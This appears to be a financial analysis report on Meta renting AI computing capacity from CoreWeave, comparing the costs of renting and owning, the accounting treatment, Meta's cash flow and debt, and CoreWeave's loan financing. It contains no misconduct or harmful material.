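Few of Meta's deals have both a published price and a published power capacity, which are needed to calculate the cost per megawatt. Nebius published only a price, and the reports on Crusoe gave only the power capacity. The pending Crux AI deal comes closest, at about 375 megawatts for five years and "tens of billions of dollars". At $20 billion, the lowest amount that phrase allows, Meta would pay $10.7 million per megawatt per year. At $30 billion, it would pay $16 million.

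CoreWeave's revenue provides a check on the cost of renting. It was $5.13 billion in 2025, while the company's active power grew from about 360 to 850 megawatts. Dividing the revenue by the average of the two power figures, 605 megawatts, gives $8.5 million per megawatt-year. The same calculation for 2024 gives $8.8 million.

| Basis for the price | Price per megawatt-year | Capacity that $3.5 billion a year would rent |
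|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's average revenue in 2025 | $8.5 million | About 410 megawatts |
| Crux AI, if the deal is worth $20 billion | $10.7 million | About 330 megawatts |
| Crux AI, if the deal is worth $30 billion | $16 million | About 220 megawatts |

Meta's order therefore probably covers between 220 and 410 megawatts, or up to about 490 if the payments cover only five years. The top of that range is doubtful because most of the machines CoreWeave was renting out in 2025 were older than Vera Rubin and had cost less per megawatt, and some of its active power may not have been bringing in revenue yet. The Crux figures also have weaknesses, since the deal uses Google's chips, wasn't final in early December 2026, and may leave some of the daily work to Meta.

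Even 410 megawatts would be well under half of El Paso's planned gigawatt.

### What would the same capacity cost Meta to own?

The calculation below spreads the cost of buildings over 20 years and of chips over six years, about the length of the CoreWeave order. El Paso's budget works out to $14 million per megawatt for the buildings and long-lived equipment, and the Hyperion figures suggest $40 million per megawatt for the chips and what goes with them.

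The calculation treats each purchase like a mortgage, with equal yearly payments that cover the price and the interest, because the owner has to borrow the money or use cash that could have earned a return elsewhere. At 5 percent over six years, the $40 million of chips costs $7.9 million a year. Simple depreciation, which divides the price by six and leaves out interest, would give $6.7 million a year.

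Running the machines adds to the cost. At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a megawatt in constant use costs about $0.5 million a year. Staff, repairs and software add an assumed $1 million.

CoreWeave has the same kinds of cost but pays more to borrow. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) gives CoreWeave's net interest expense for the first half of 2026 as $1.176 billion, against $35.6 billion of scheduled principal payments at the end of June. Doubling the interest to cover a year gives a rate of 6.6 percent. That is probably too low, because CoreWeave's debt was growing and its average over those six months was smaller than the June figure. Its shareholders also expect a return. The calculation therefore uses 8 percent as CoreWeave's cost of capital and assumes that a tenth of its price is profit after all costs, including capital.

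| Estimated cost per megawatt-year | Meta owns | CoreWeave supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and related equipment | $7.9 million | $8.7 million |
| Buildings and long-lived equipment | $1.1 million | $1.4 million |
| Electricity | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Staff, repairs and software | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Supplier's profit | None | $1.3 million |
| Total | $10.5 million | $12.9 million |

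By this estimate, renting costs 22 percent more than building. The estimated rent of $12.9 million also falls within the other method's range of $8.5 million to $16 million, which is some reason to think the assumptions are roughly right.

At that price, the order would cover about 270 megawatts for six years. Owning the same capacity would cost Meta about $17 billion over those six years, or $4 billion less than it has agreed to pay CoreWeave.

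The buildings account for only a tenth of the cost of ownership, so El Paso's headline figure is misleading. On these assumptions, running the full gigawatt would cost Meta about $10.5 billion a year, which is more than the entire original budget of $10 billion.

All of this assumes Meta could have had the same machines in its own buildings at the same time. It also leaves out taxes.

### What could change the answer?

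The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the utilization row, where the costs are per megawatt-year of actual use.

| Assumption | Owning | Renting | Renting compared with owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $10.5 million | $12.9 million | 22 percent more |
| CoreWeave makes no profit | $10.5 million | $11.6 million | 10 percent more |
| Profit is a quarter of CoreWeave's price | $10.5 million | $15.5 million | 47 percent more |
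| CoreWeave's cost of capital is 6 percent | $10.5 million | $12.1 million | 15 percent more |
| CoreWeave's cost of capital is 11 percent | $10.5 million | $14.2 million | 34 percent more |
| Chips cost $30 million per megawatt | $8.6 million | $10.5 million | 23 percent more |
| Chips stay useful for eight years, and the rent stays the same | $8.8 million | $12.9 million | 46 percent more |
| Meta uses its own machines 70 percent of the time and rented ones 90 percent | $15.0 million | $14.3 million | 5 percent less |

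The comparison depends heavily on CoreWeave's profit on Meta's order, which nobody outside the company can see. CoreWeave as a whole lost $1.2 billion in 2025, partly because it was growing so quickly, but its customers may also have been paying less than the full cost of their machines. If CoreWeave lost a tenth of what Meta pays for its order, renting would cost Meta about the same as owning, and CoreWeave's investors would cover that loss.

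Profit and borrowing costs can also rise or fall together. Renting costs 3 percent more than owning if there is no profit and the cost of capital is 6 percent, and 61 percent more if profit is a quarter of the price and the cost of capital is 11 percent. Owning the machines that $21 billion would rent could therefore have cost Meta between $13 billion and $20 billion.

Chip prices hardly change the comparison because both companies have to buy chips, but renting can change who bears the risk of a price increase. Meta (2026) gave higher component prices as the main reason for raising its spending forecast for the year in April. CoreWeave buys components in the same market. If its order form with Meta fixes the rent, later price increases reduce CoreWeave's profit, but if the form lets CoreWeave pass them on, Meta pays for them.

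### How long will the chips stay useful?

If the chips stay useful for eight years, an owner gets two more years of work from machines it has already paid for, whereas a renter's machines stay with CoreWeave when the order ends. CoreWeave may have expected this and lowered its price, since it could rent the machines to someone else after 2032. If CoreWeave set its price assuming an eight-year life, renting would cost about 25 percent more than owning, instead of 46 percent.

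Renting only partly protects Meta if chips have a shorter useful life. If much better chips came out in 2030, Meta could replace its own machines early and lose their remaining value. But it would have to keep paying CoreWeave for the old rented ones until 2032, because the 2023 agreement gives it no right to leave for better chips. Renting protects Meta if machines break down, since CoreWeave has to keep them running to earn its full fee. It also protects Meta if old chips are worth very little after the order ends.

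Meta carries most of the risk that the chips will become outdated, even though CoreWeave owns them, because the order runs for about as long as the chips are likely to last. A two-year contract would protect Meta much more.

### How busy will the machines be?

Idle machines cost almost as much as busy ones. This applies to rented machines too, because Meta pays CoreWeave for reserved capacity even when it goes unused. Utilization therefore affects the comparison only if Meta keeps its own machines busier than the rented ones, or vice versa.

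If Meta used its rented machines 90 percent of the time, owning would be cheaper as long as its own machines were busy more than about 73 percent of the time. A company that builds for demand several years away could easily fall below that at first. But Meta might use its own machines for steady work and keep rented ones free for busy periods, which would make renting even more expensive per hour of work.

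Better software could also leave machines idle. Susan Li told investors in October that Muse models had processed content in offline tests at more than 80 percent lower cost per unit than Meta's earlier systems, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Meta hasn't shown the same saving in live use. If it achieves it, processing content will take far fewer machines, but the rent will stay the same. Meta would then need other work for the idle machines, and it expects to have plenty.

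### How renting and owning appear in the accounts

The equipment and buildings for 270 megawatts of computing capacity would cost Meta about $14.6 billion, or about a tenth of its expected capital expenditure for 2026. Meta would report the full amount as capital expenditure, mostly before the machines had done much work. Renting the same capacity adds nothing to capital expenditure, either when Meta signs the contract or later.

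Meta buys a service from CoreWeave, not an asset. When it signs a contract, it owes nothing for machines that CoreWeave hasn't yet delivered, so the future payments appear only as a contractual commitment in a note to the accounts. Meta then deducts the fees from profit as it uses the machines.

| | At signing | When the machines or buildings are ready | Effect on profit | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
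| Cloud service | Commitment in a note | No asset or debt | The fee | None |
| Operating lease | Future lease payments in a note | A right to use the property, and a matching liability | Rent, usually the same amount each year | None |
| Finance lease | Future lease payments in a note | An asset and a matching liability | Depreciation and interest | The part of each payment that reduces the liability |
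| Purchase | Commitment in a note, if Meta can't cancel | An asset, plus a debt if Meta borrows | Depreciation, plus any interest | The full price, as Meta pays it |

An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent than a finance lease is. In its July results, Meta (2026) calculated free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, by subtracting both purchases and principal payments on finance leases.

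Renting keeps Meta's capital expenditure down but can reduce its operating profit compared with owning. On the central estimate, 270 megawatts would cost $3.5 billion a year to rent. If Meta owned the machines and buildings, its yearly operating costs would be about $2.4 billion: $1.8 billion of depreciation on the chips, $0.2 billion on the buildings, and $0.4 billion for electricity, staff and other running costs. Meta would also have financing costs, but companies report interest below operating profit. CoreWeave's fee covers CoreWeave's own interest and profit, and Meta counts the whole fee as an operating cost.

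Renting also spreads out Meta's cash payments. Meta would pay $14.6 billion early and fairly little afterward if it owned the capacity, whereas it pays $3.5 billion each year to rent. A large rental contract can therefore improve free cash flow when Meta would otherwise be building, and reduce it several years later.

### Could a cloud contract count as a lease?

Under US accounting rules, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control of a particular asset for a period, whatever the companies call the contract. To have control, the customer must receive nearly all the benefit of the asset and decide how to use it.

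An ordinary cloud customer doesn't meet this test because the provider can run the customer's work on any machine. Meta's order comes closer because CoreWeave described the capacity as "dedicated", so no other customer can use it, and Meta chooses which models to run. The answer may depend on whether CoreWeave can move Meta's work to other machines when that suits CoreWeave. If it can, Meta doesn't control any particular machine. A right to replace broken machines wouldn't be enough, because suppliers of leased equipment normally have that too. Any such terms are in the unpublished order forms.

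In its first-quarter accounts, Meta listed its cloud contracts among its contractual commitments, separately from its leases, so it appears to treat the contracts as services.

Meta's accounts don't name suppliers, so the leases could include a neocloud deal. Crusoe's is the most likely because it may be for buildings. CoreWeave's orders are probably among the commitments. If Meta had to treat those orders as leases, it would record a liability as each group of machines came into service, and payments under a finance lease would raise its reported capital expenditure.

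Leases can also stay off the balance sheet for years. BTW Media explains that a company may sign a lease long before the building is ready, but the payments don't become a liability until the lease starts. At the end of June 2026, Meta's balance sheet showed $28.7 billion of operating lease liabilities, about a tenth of the lease payments it had promised for property it couldn't yet use. The comparison is inexact because companies discount lease liabilities to reflect the interest they could earn before each payment is due. In July, Meta signed another $68 billion of data center leases that start in 2027 and 2028, according to Arkolith. These leases were worth nearly twice Meta's capital expenditure for the whole third quarter, but signing them didn't add to that expenditure.

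### Can Meta still pay for this from its own income?

Meta reported that its operations brought in $115.8 billion of cash in 2025 and that $43.6 billion was left after capital expenditure. That implies capital expenditure of $72.2 billion. The forecast for 2026 is about twice as much, at $135 billion to $145 billion.

Meta has raised the lower end of its forecast three times this year. The forecast began at $115–135 billion, rose to $125–145 billion in April, narrowed to $130–145 billion in July, and reached its current range in October. The upper end has not changed since April.

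| 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Cash and securities at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion | $81.2 billion |
| Second quarter | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion | $90.3 billion |
| Third quarter | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | -$2.1 billion | $82.4 billion |

The last figure for cash and securities comes from 金融界's *Meta(META.US)Q3营收同比增长26%至646亿美元 近百亿诉讼费用拖累营业利润下滑37%* (2026), a Chinese report on the quarter.

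Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so it would need to spend between $49 billion and $59 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its forecast. Even $49 billion would be 41 percent more than it spent in the third quarter. If operations brought in $36.2 billion, as they did in the last quarter of 2025, free cash flow would be between -$13 billion and -$23 billion. It may not fall that far because Meta expects record revenue, but another negative quarter seems very likely.

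### Did the legal settlements cause the shortfall?

Legal costs explain the drop in Meta's third-quarter operating profit but very little of its negative free cash flow. Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for an August agreement with US state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reported that operating profit fell from $20.54 billion to $12.99 billion. Without the charge, it would have risen 11 percent, to about $22.88 billion.

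Meta has not yet paid most of that money. The settlement requires it to pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Spread evenly, the smaller amount is about $1.2 billion a year. Even if Meta had paid a full year's share in the third quarter, excluding that payment would still leave its free cash flow for the quarter at about -$0.9 billion.

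Free cash flow fell from $10.63 billion a year earlier because capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion, while cash from operations rose by only about $2.8 billion.

Legal costs could still seriously reduce Meta's cash. On the day Meta published its results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Gerut reported that Meta plans to appeal. If the penalty stands, it will cost Meta more than the whole CoreWeave order.

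### The turn to debt

Meta borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which raised its long-term debt from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion. It also bought back none of its own shares in the first half of 2026, after spending $22.9 billion on them in the first half of 2025. At the end of June, its cash and securities still exceeded its long-term debt by $6.6 billion, down from $22.8 billion six months earlier.

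Meta may borrow much more. A document it sent to shareholders in October describes three scenarios that its board saw in May. According to EconoTimes, management told advisers that under these scenarios Meta might have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years, possibly starting as soon as fall 2026. Meta had not committed to raising that amount. It could also raise money by selling a planned new class of shares without voting rights, as The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) noted. Selling these shares would reduce existing shareholders' portion of the profits, but Zuckerberg would keep his control of the votes.

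Most of the cost of what Meta has built hasn't yet been deducted from its profits. In the first half of 2026 it paid $49.1 billion for property and equipment but deducted only $12.4 billion from profit for depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for assets such as patents). That charge was 50 percent higher than a year earlier, and it will keep rising as new data centers open. If CoreWeave's machines arrive in 2027 as planned, the rent for them will begin to reduce profit at about the same time.

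## Why does Meta rent and build at the same time?

Meta says it rents because cloud companies can supply computers in 2026 and 2027, sooner than it can open enough data centers of its own. That explains why it rents, but not why it agreed to pay CoreWeave until 2032. A contract that long makes more sense if Meta expects to be short of computing capacity for years, or if CoreWeave would not offer a shorter one at an acceptable price, though Meta has confirmed neither.

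### What Meta has said

Susan Li announced in October 2025, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), that Meta would both build and rent. She said its computing needs had grown well beyond what it had expected three months earlier. Meta was also preparing sites it could fill quickly in later years, and forming partnerships that gave it "option value", meaning it could take more capacity later but didn't have to.

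In April 2026, a month after the CoreWeave order, an analyst on Meta's call with investors asked about 2027, and Li replied that Meta had "continued to underestimate our compute needs" even while adding capacity quickly. Meta had just raised its spending forecast for 2026, which it attributed on the call to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, data center costs for later years (Meta, 2026). Fortune (2026) instead presented Li's remark as the reason for the increase. The difference matters because more expensive chips raise Meta's spending without giving it more computing.

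On Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Cantor Fitzgerald analyst Deepak Mathivanan asked what the cloud contracts offered Meta besides near-term capacity. Chad Heaton, Meta's vice president of finance, said the contracts would come online during 2026 and 2027, whereas much of Meta's own and leased data center space would arrive in later years. He said the capacity would mainly support AI and mentioned no other benefit.

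By July, Meta wanted as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027, because it was confident it could use it. For 2028 and beyond, it planned to secure land and power first and decide about chips later. "We'll have turned over a lot of cards by then," Li said. On the follow-up call the same day, she told analysts that cloud deals were the fastest way to add capacity in 2026 and 2027, because Meta needs so long to build its own and cloud providers had "pre-staged capacity available". Over the long term, she said, Meta's own data centers give it more efficiency and control.

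In October 2026, Meta was still working on its budget and capacity plans for 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026). The company promised more specific guidance with its fourth-quarter results.

When Li and Heaton explained the cloud contracts, they discussed them as a group. Neither gave a reason for the CoreWeave order in particular.

### Five possible explanations

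Speed is the only reason Meta has clearly given for its cloud contracts. The other explanations in the table are inferences from its contracts and accounts, though Meta has given some of the same reasons for its data center ventures.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Has Meta given this reason for its cloud contracts? |
|---|---|---|
| Renting fills the gap until new sites open | Rented machines arrive first, and Meta rents less once its own sites are running | Yes, in April and July 2026 |
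| Renting gives earlier access to power and new chips | The supplier already has power, and Meta gets chips it couldn't get as soon by itself | Partly: Li mentioned capacity that providers had prepared, but not new chips |
| Renting hedges against uncertain demand | Short contracts, or a right to cancel | No, but it gave flexibility as a reason for the BlackRock venture |
| Renting moves construction and hardware risk to the supplier | The supplier pays for delays, overruns and breakdowns | No |
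| Renting spreads payments over time | Meta rents more when it is short of cash | No, but it described the BlackRock venture as a source of funding |

Analysts have also suggested that Meta might rent computing capacity for one kind of work and build it for another. In July, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg whether Meta was buying capacity as a stopgap or because training and inference need different chips. Zuckerberg chose neither explanation and answered that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". Dividing the work this way would fit what is known, since Prometheus mainly trains models and CoreWeave advertised Meta's order as inference capacity. But if Meta is short of machines for everything, it may run each job wherever capacity is available.

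### Does renting fill a gap?

The start dates fit this explanation well. Meta's CoreWeave capacity reportedly begins in 2027, and El Paso opens from 2028.

The rental end dates suggest that Meta isn't using CoreWeave's machines only until its El Paso data center opens. If it were, it would be paying for about four years of capacity it no longer needed, rather than looking for a contract of a year or so.

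The explanation works better if the gap is a general shortage of computing, which opening one campus would not end. If Meta remains short, as Li expects, it will use El Paso and the rented machines together, and the CoreWeave contract will end when the chips are getting old rather than when a building opens.

Benjamin Black of Deutsche Bank asked Li when Meta's own infrastructure would start to reduce its need for outside cloud companies. She replied that the cloud deals were meant to add capacity faster in 2026 and 2027, and that Meta was still investing heavily in owned and leased data centers. She didn't say when Meta would rent less.

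The contract may also be long because CoreWeave has to buy new chips for Meta and borrow to pay for them, which gives it good reason to want rent for most of the chips' useful life. CoreWeave's contracts for new capacity average about five years, which suggests that other customers accept similar terms. Meta may have agreed to a contract running to 2032 so that it could get machines in 2027.

### Did Meta need CoreWeave's power or its chips?

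At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had contracts for more than two gigawatts of power that it was not yet using. This fits Li's description of capacity that providers had prepared in advance. Meta would have needed years to find sites and obtain grid connections for that much power.

"Pre-staged" did not mean ready to use. Meta placed its order on March 31, 2026, so it would wait nine months even if service started on the first day of 2027. That is still much shorter than the wait in El Paso, where at least 26 months will pass between groundbreaking and the first capacity in 2028. The comparison makes CoreWeave look somewhat faster than it is, because CoreWeave began preparing before Meta ordered.

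The evidence that Meta rents to get new chips early is weaker. The Vera Rubin machines it is buying for Prometheus will probably arrive before the rented ones, so it probably did not need CoreWeave for early access. Renting may still have got Meta more of the chips than it could have bought and housed itself.

Earlier access to power and finished buildings therefore explains Meta's renting better than earlier access to chips does. This explanation is closely related to the first, since Meta has a gap to fill in large part because it lacks powered buildings.

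### Is a contract to 2032 a hedge?

The CoreWeave contract is a poor hedge against uncertain demand because the 2023 agreement gives Meta no general right to cancel and stop paying if it needs less computing. Renting by the month would be far more flexible, but CoreWeave would probably charge more and might not buy new machines on those terms.

Meta has kept more flexibility in El Paso through four-year leases. When Li spoke of flexibility in July, she meant partnerships such as the one with BlackRock and delaying chip purchases for 2028. She described the cloud deals only as a way to get capacity quickly.

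In April she said that if Meta needed less capacity than it expected, it could bring capacity online more slowly, or spend less in later years while it grew into what it had built. Meta can do this with its own data centers, but that wouldn't reduce what it owes CoreWeave for machines it has already reserved. So the more Meta rents on fixed terms, the less of its spending it can slow down.

CoreWeave does protect Meta against having too few machines, a mistake Meta had made repeatedly by Li's account. "I would be the first person to say we've underestimated our compute demand," she told analysts in April. If Meta fears a shortage more than a surplus, a fixed reservation is useful because no other customer can take the machines. The option in the September 2025 order was a better hedge because it let Meta wait before committing to more. But Meta used that option within months, which suggests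 it had become more confident about demand or more worried about supply.

### Who carries the risk of delay and breakdown?

Meta has moved a good deal of risk to CoreWeave, which has to pay for repairs. CoreWeave also has to pay for cost overruns unless the order lets it raise the rent.

But Meta still bears the consequences of a delay, and the contract provides little compensation. In April, Li called the timing of cloud deals and deliveries "a big one" among the uncertainties in Meta's expense forecast.

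Meta has also shown little wish to avoid construction risk elsewhere. It manages construction in El Paso and Louisiana, even though outside investors own most of those ventures. Li's July remark about control is consistent with this, since Meta has more say over when capacity arrives if it builds the data center itself. Moving risk to CoreWeave is a benefit of renting, but probably not the main reason for it.

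### Was Meta trying to spread its payments?

Renting lets Meta pay CoreWeave for machines as it uses them instead of buying them upfront. Fortune (2026) reported that Li listed cloud spending among the causes of higher infrastructure costs in the first quarter of 2026, along with depreciation and the cost of running data centers.

The timing is weaker evidence that Meta rented because it was short of cash. When Meta signed the order, its free cash flow was still strongly positive. Four weeks later, Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt asked Li how far Meta would raise its capital expenditure if that meant borrowing and negative free cash flow. She answered that Meta was not "optimizing for a specific cash flow level this year".

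Cash became a more serious constraint for Meta later in the year, as its free cash flow shrank and then turned negative. Spreading out payments over time is therefore a more plausible reason for the contracts it was negotiating in December than for the CoreWeave order in March.

### A worked example

An example shows when renting for six years makes sense. Suppose a company is planning for 2027 through 2032. It needs 100 megawatts in 2027. From 2028 on, it will need either 100 or 300 megawatts, and it will find out which at the start of 2028. Each megawatt it uses for a year is worth $30 million to it.

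The company can rent machines from 2027 for $13 million per megawatt-year, but it has to decide now how much to rent and keep paying until the end of 2032. Its own capacity opens in 2028 and costs $10.5 million per megawatt-year. Of that, $1 million is for the buildings, which the company has to order now. The other $9.5 million is for chips, electricity and staff, which it can commit to once it knows the demand. The costs are rounded from the estimates for Meta and CoreWeave. The other numbers are invented, and the example ignores interest between years.

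The company compares three plans. It can build data centers for all 300 megawatts and go without machines in 2027. It can rent 100 megawatts from 2027 and another 200 from 2028. Or it can rent 100 megawatts from 2027 and build its own data centers for the other 200.

| Value minus cost, 2027–2032 | High demand | Low demand | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build only | $29.25 billion | $8.75 billion | $19.0 billion |
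| Rent only | $27.2 billion | -$2.8 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Rent 100 megawatts, build for 200 | $29.7 billion | $9.2 billion | $19.45 billion |

For example, if the company both rents and builds, and demand is high, it uses 100 megawatts for six years and 200 for five, or 1,600 megawatt-years, worth $48 billion. It pays $7.8 billion in rent and $10.5 billion for its own capacity, leaving $29.7 billion.

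Renting everything is by far the worst plan if demand is low, because the company has to pay for 200 megawatts of machines that it doesn't use. A mix of renting and building does much better because its unused capacity is empty buildings, which cost only $1 billion to keep over five years. The company protects itself against low demand by delaying the chips for its own buildings, as Meta plans to do for 2028 and beyond, and the fixed rental adds no protection.

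The mix's advantage here comes entirely from having machines in 2027. Demand uncertainty isn't the reason for renting, because the mix beats building alone by $0.45 billion whether demand is high or low. The mix costs $2.55 billion more than building alone and provides 100 extra megawatts for one year, or $25.5 million per megawatt. This is almost twice the yearly rent, because the company also has to keep renting for five years when it could have used its own cheaper capacity. If a megawatt in 2027 were worth only $20 million, building alone would be the better choice.

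The answer also depends on how long Meta's own buildings take to finish. If they opened in 2029, renting would give Meta two extra years of computing capacity at an average of $18 million per megawatt-year. A delay at its El Paso data center would also make the CoreWeave order look better.

Suppose a supplier offered the 100 megawatts for 2027 alone, at $20 million per megawatt. The company could take that offer, build for 300 megawatts, and come out $0.55 billion ahead of the six-year mix. A company that needs rented capacity for only one year should therefore prefer a short contract to a long one, even at a high price. Meta accepted a long contract, so either it could not get that many new machines for a short period at a tolerable price, or it expects to need them until 2032.

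### The case against spending so much

The main worry is that Meta will build and rent more than it can use profitably. Its shares fell sharply after it announced higher spending in October 2025 because investors feared the investment would not pay off, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). A year later, according to Gerut, Melissa Otto, who heads Visible Alpha research at S&P Global, wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for them.

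Some analysts were more relaxed. In AM 920 The Answer's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*, Debra Aho Williamson, founder of the research firm Sonata Insights, called the attention to Meta's AI spending "completely warranted" but thought revenue growth of 26 percent showed that AI was working in Meta's advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue again grew 26 percent, or $13.4 billion, while capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion. Comparing the two increases doesn't settle the argument, because data centers and chips bought in one quarter should bring in revenue for several years, and advertising would have grown somewhat without them.

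Much of the new capacity is for products that have hardly begun to earn money. Zuckerberg told investors in April that Meta had no "very precise plan" for how quickly each product would grow. By October, management thought the new AI businesses could start contributing revenue in 2027, according to AlphaSense. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) reported that Muse might become highly profitable within a few years. Meta's payments to CoreWeave will probably start before it knows whether these forecasts are right.

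Meta's record of underestimating its computing needs is some evidence that it isn't overbuilding, but weaker evidence than it seems. Li suggested in April that every team at Meta would probably like more computing, but teams may well ask for more when they don't pay the full price themselves. Meta tries to control this by comparing the expected return on each request when it sets its budget. Li's most useful example is Reels, Meta's short-video product, which she said extra capacity had helped grow in the past.

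In July, Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked whether the limits on building would disappear for other companies when they disappeared for Meta, and whether companies would then overbuild. Li answered that Meta hoped to have enough good uses for everything it was building, but she did not say what would happen if its rivals had too much. Otto expected technology companies' infrastructure spending to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. If demand falls short, many companies could have spare machines at the same time.

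Renting also means paying for the supplier's profit and its higher borrowing costs. Black asked a related question about when Meta would need less outside cloud capacity, though he did not accuse Meta of overpaying. Li acknowledged that Meta's own data centers were more efficient in the long run, but said speed matters more than efficiency in 2026 and 2027. In the worked example, speed justifies renting only if the early machines are very valuable.

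A related criticism is that Meta spends so much because its rivals do. Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo raised a similar doubt in July when he asked whether Meta needed its own frontier model if good models became available for anyone to download. Zuckerberg replied that such models were not as strong as the best ones, and that Meta could not safely rely on other companies to keep releasing them. Even if Gawrelski's doubt is justified, it applies mostly to training, because Meta would still need machines to run someone else's free model for the billions of people who use its apps.

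### Is building too early the better mistake?

In October 2025, Zuckerberg responded to the argument that Meta was building too much. "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," he told analysts. Some people expect AI to surpass human abilities within a few years, while others think it will take much longer, and he wanted Meta to have enough computing ready for the fastest case. If progress was slower, Meta could use the machines to improve its recommendations and advertising, where he thought a lack of computing was already causing it to miss profitable opportunities. It might also sell capacity to others. The very worst case, in his view, was that Meta would have built a couple of years too early. It would then take some losses and pause building while it grew into the extra capacity.

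This argument assumes that missing a large new market would cost Meta more than having unused equipment for a few years. That is plausible for a company with Meta's income, but nobody can measure the value of a market that doesn't exist yet. Zuckerberg also treated the fallbacks as separate, but they may fail together, because few other companies will want to buy Meta's spare capacity if AI products disappoint everywhere.

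Building too early also costs much less than buying chips too early. Suppose a building lasts 20 years and its chips last six. At the prices estimated for El Paso and Hyperion, two idle years would waste a tenth of the building's cost, or about $1.4 million per megawatt, and a third of the chips' cost, or about $13 million per megawatt. Meta accounts for this in its plan for 2028 by leaving the chips until later.

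Leaving rented machines idle is even more expensive. At the estimated rent, two years of unused CoreWeave capacity would cost Meta about $26 million per megawatt, and pausing construction in El Paso would not reduce that bill.

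## Can CoreWeave deliver what it has promised?

CoreWeave will probably deliver most of the machines Meta has ordered, though some may arrive late. It has signed contracts for far more computing than it can yet supply, and it has to borrow heavily to build the rest. In October 2026, investors became so worried about its debts that its bonds fell to prices typical of a company in distress. The risk to Meta is greatest before its machines arrive, because a supplier short of money is more likely to stop buying new chips than to switch off chips that are already earning income.

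### From a contract to working machines

CoreWeave generally signs a customer before buying the equipment. For a large contract, it sets up a subsidiary, which borrows from banks and investors and pledges the chips and the customer's contract as security. These loans are usually delayed-draw term loans, which let the subsidiary borrow in stages. CoreWeave buys the servers, installs them in a data center that it often leases, and connects the customer. The customer's fees cover the running costs, interest and loan repayments, and the parent company receives what is left.

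Until June 2027, the CoreWeave subsidiary can draw on the $8.5 billion loan secured by Meta's contracts, and it must repay everything by March 31, 2032, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026). It could borrow about $7.5 billion at first and the rest once the machines were running steadily, CoreWeave announced. CoreWeave itself guarantees the loan only against specified "bad acts", such as fraud.

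CoreWeave took out two more loans of this kind in the next five months, and both cost more. Each loan's interest rate is SOFR, a benchmark US rate, plus a margin.

| | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Customers | Meta | OpenAI and Cohere | Not named |
| Margin over SOFR | 2.25 points (or about 5.9 percent fixed) | 4.5 points | 5.5 points |
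| Ratings | A3 and A (low), both investment grade | Ba2 and BB+, both below it | Not reported |

The May figures come from CoreWeave (2026) and Friedman's *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, which notes that the same banks arranged the March and May loans on the same model. The main difference was the customer, so Meta's credit probably accounts for much of the lower rate. In August, lenders took a further risk. Their loan lasts about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Earlier loans had generally relied on contracts that lasted as long as the debt.

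That habit helps show what the Meta loan pays for. The September 2025 order ends in December 2031, before the loan is due, but Meta's optional capacity runs until April 10, 2032, ten days after the due date. The lenders therefore probably counted the option among the contracts backing the loan, and Bloomberg's value for those contracts also suggested this. If so, the machines for the new order still needed separate financing, perhaps $8 billion for the chips, based on the costs estimated earlier.

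From mid-2027, the subsidiary's income after running costs must be at least 1.15 times what it owes its lenders. The parent can take money out only if the projected ratio is at least 1.20, according to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*. If the subsidiary had $2.4 billion a year left after running costs and owed its lenders $2 billion, the ratio would be 1.20 and $400 million could go to the parent. If downtime cut the income to $2.35 billion, the subsidiary could still pay its lenders in full, but the parent would get nothing. The subsidiary must also keep its cash if a serious breach of the Meta contract gives either side the right to end it, or if the parent goes bankrupt.

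CoreWeave announced the Meta order on April 9, 2026, and asked investors for more money the same day. Its *Form 8-K* (2026) from that date describes an offer of $1.25 billion of senior notes due in 2031 and $3 billion of convertible notes due in 2032. Convertible notes pay little interest because their holders can exchange them for shares if the share price rises. The money was for general purposes, including repaying older debt, not specifically for Meta's machines.

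Fortune (2026) reported that demand was strong enough for CoreWeave to enlarge the bond sale. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* reports that by the end of April the company had sold $2.75 billion of senior notes at 9.75 percent and $4 billion of convertible debt at 1.75 percent. CoreWeave was therefore paying 9.75 percent on ordinary debt within weeks of its subsidiary borrowing against Meta's contracts at 5.9 percent.

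### Growing sales and growing interest

CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 168 percent higher than a year earlier, but its interest bill grew slightly faster, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.37 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Net interest expense | $310 million | $846 million |
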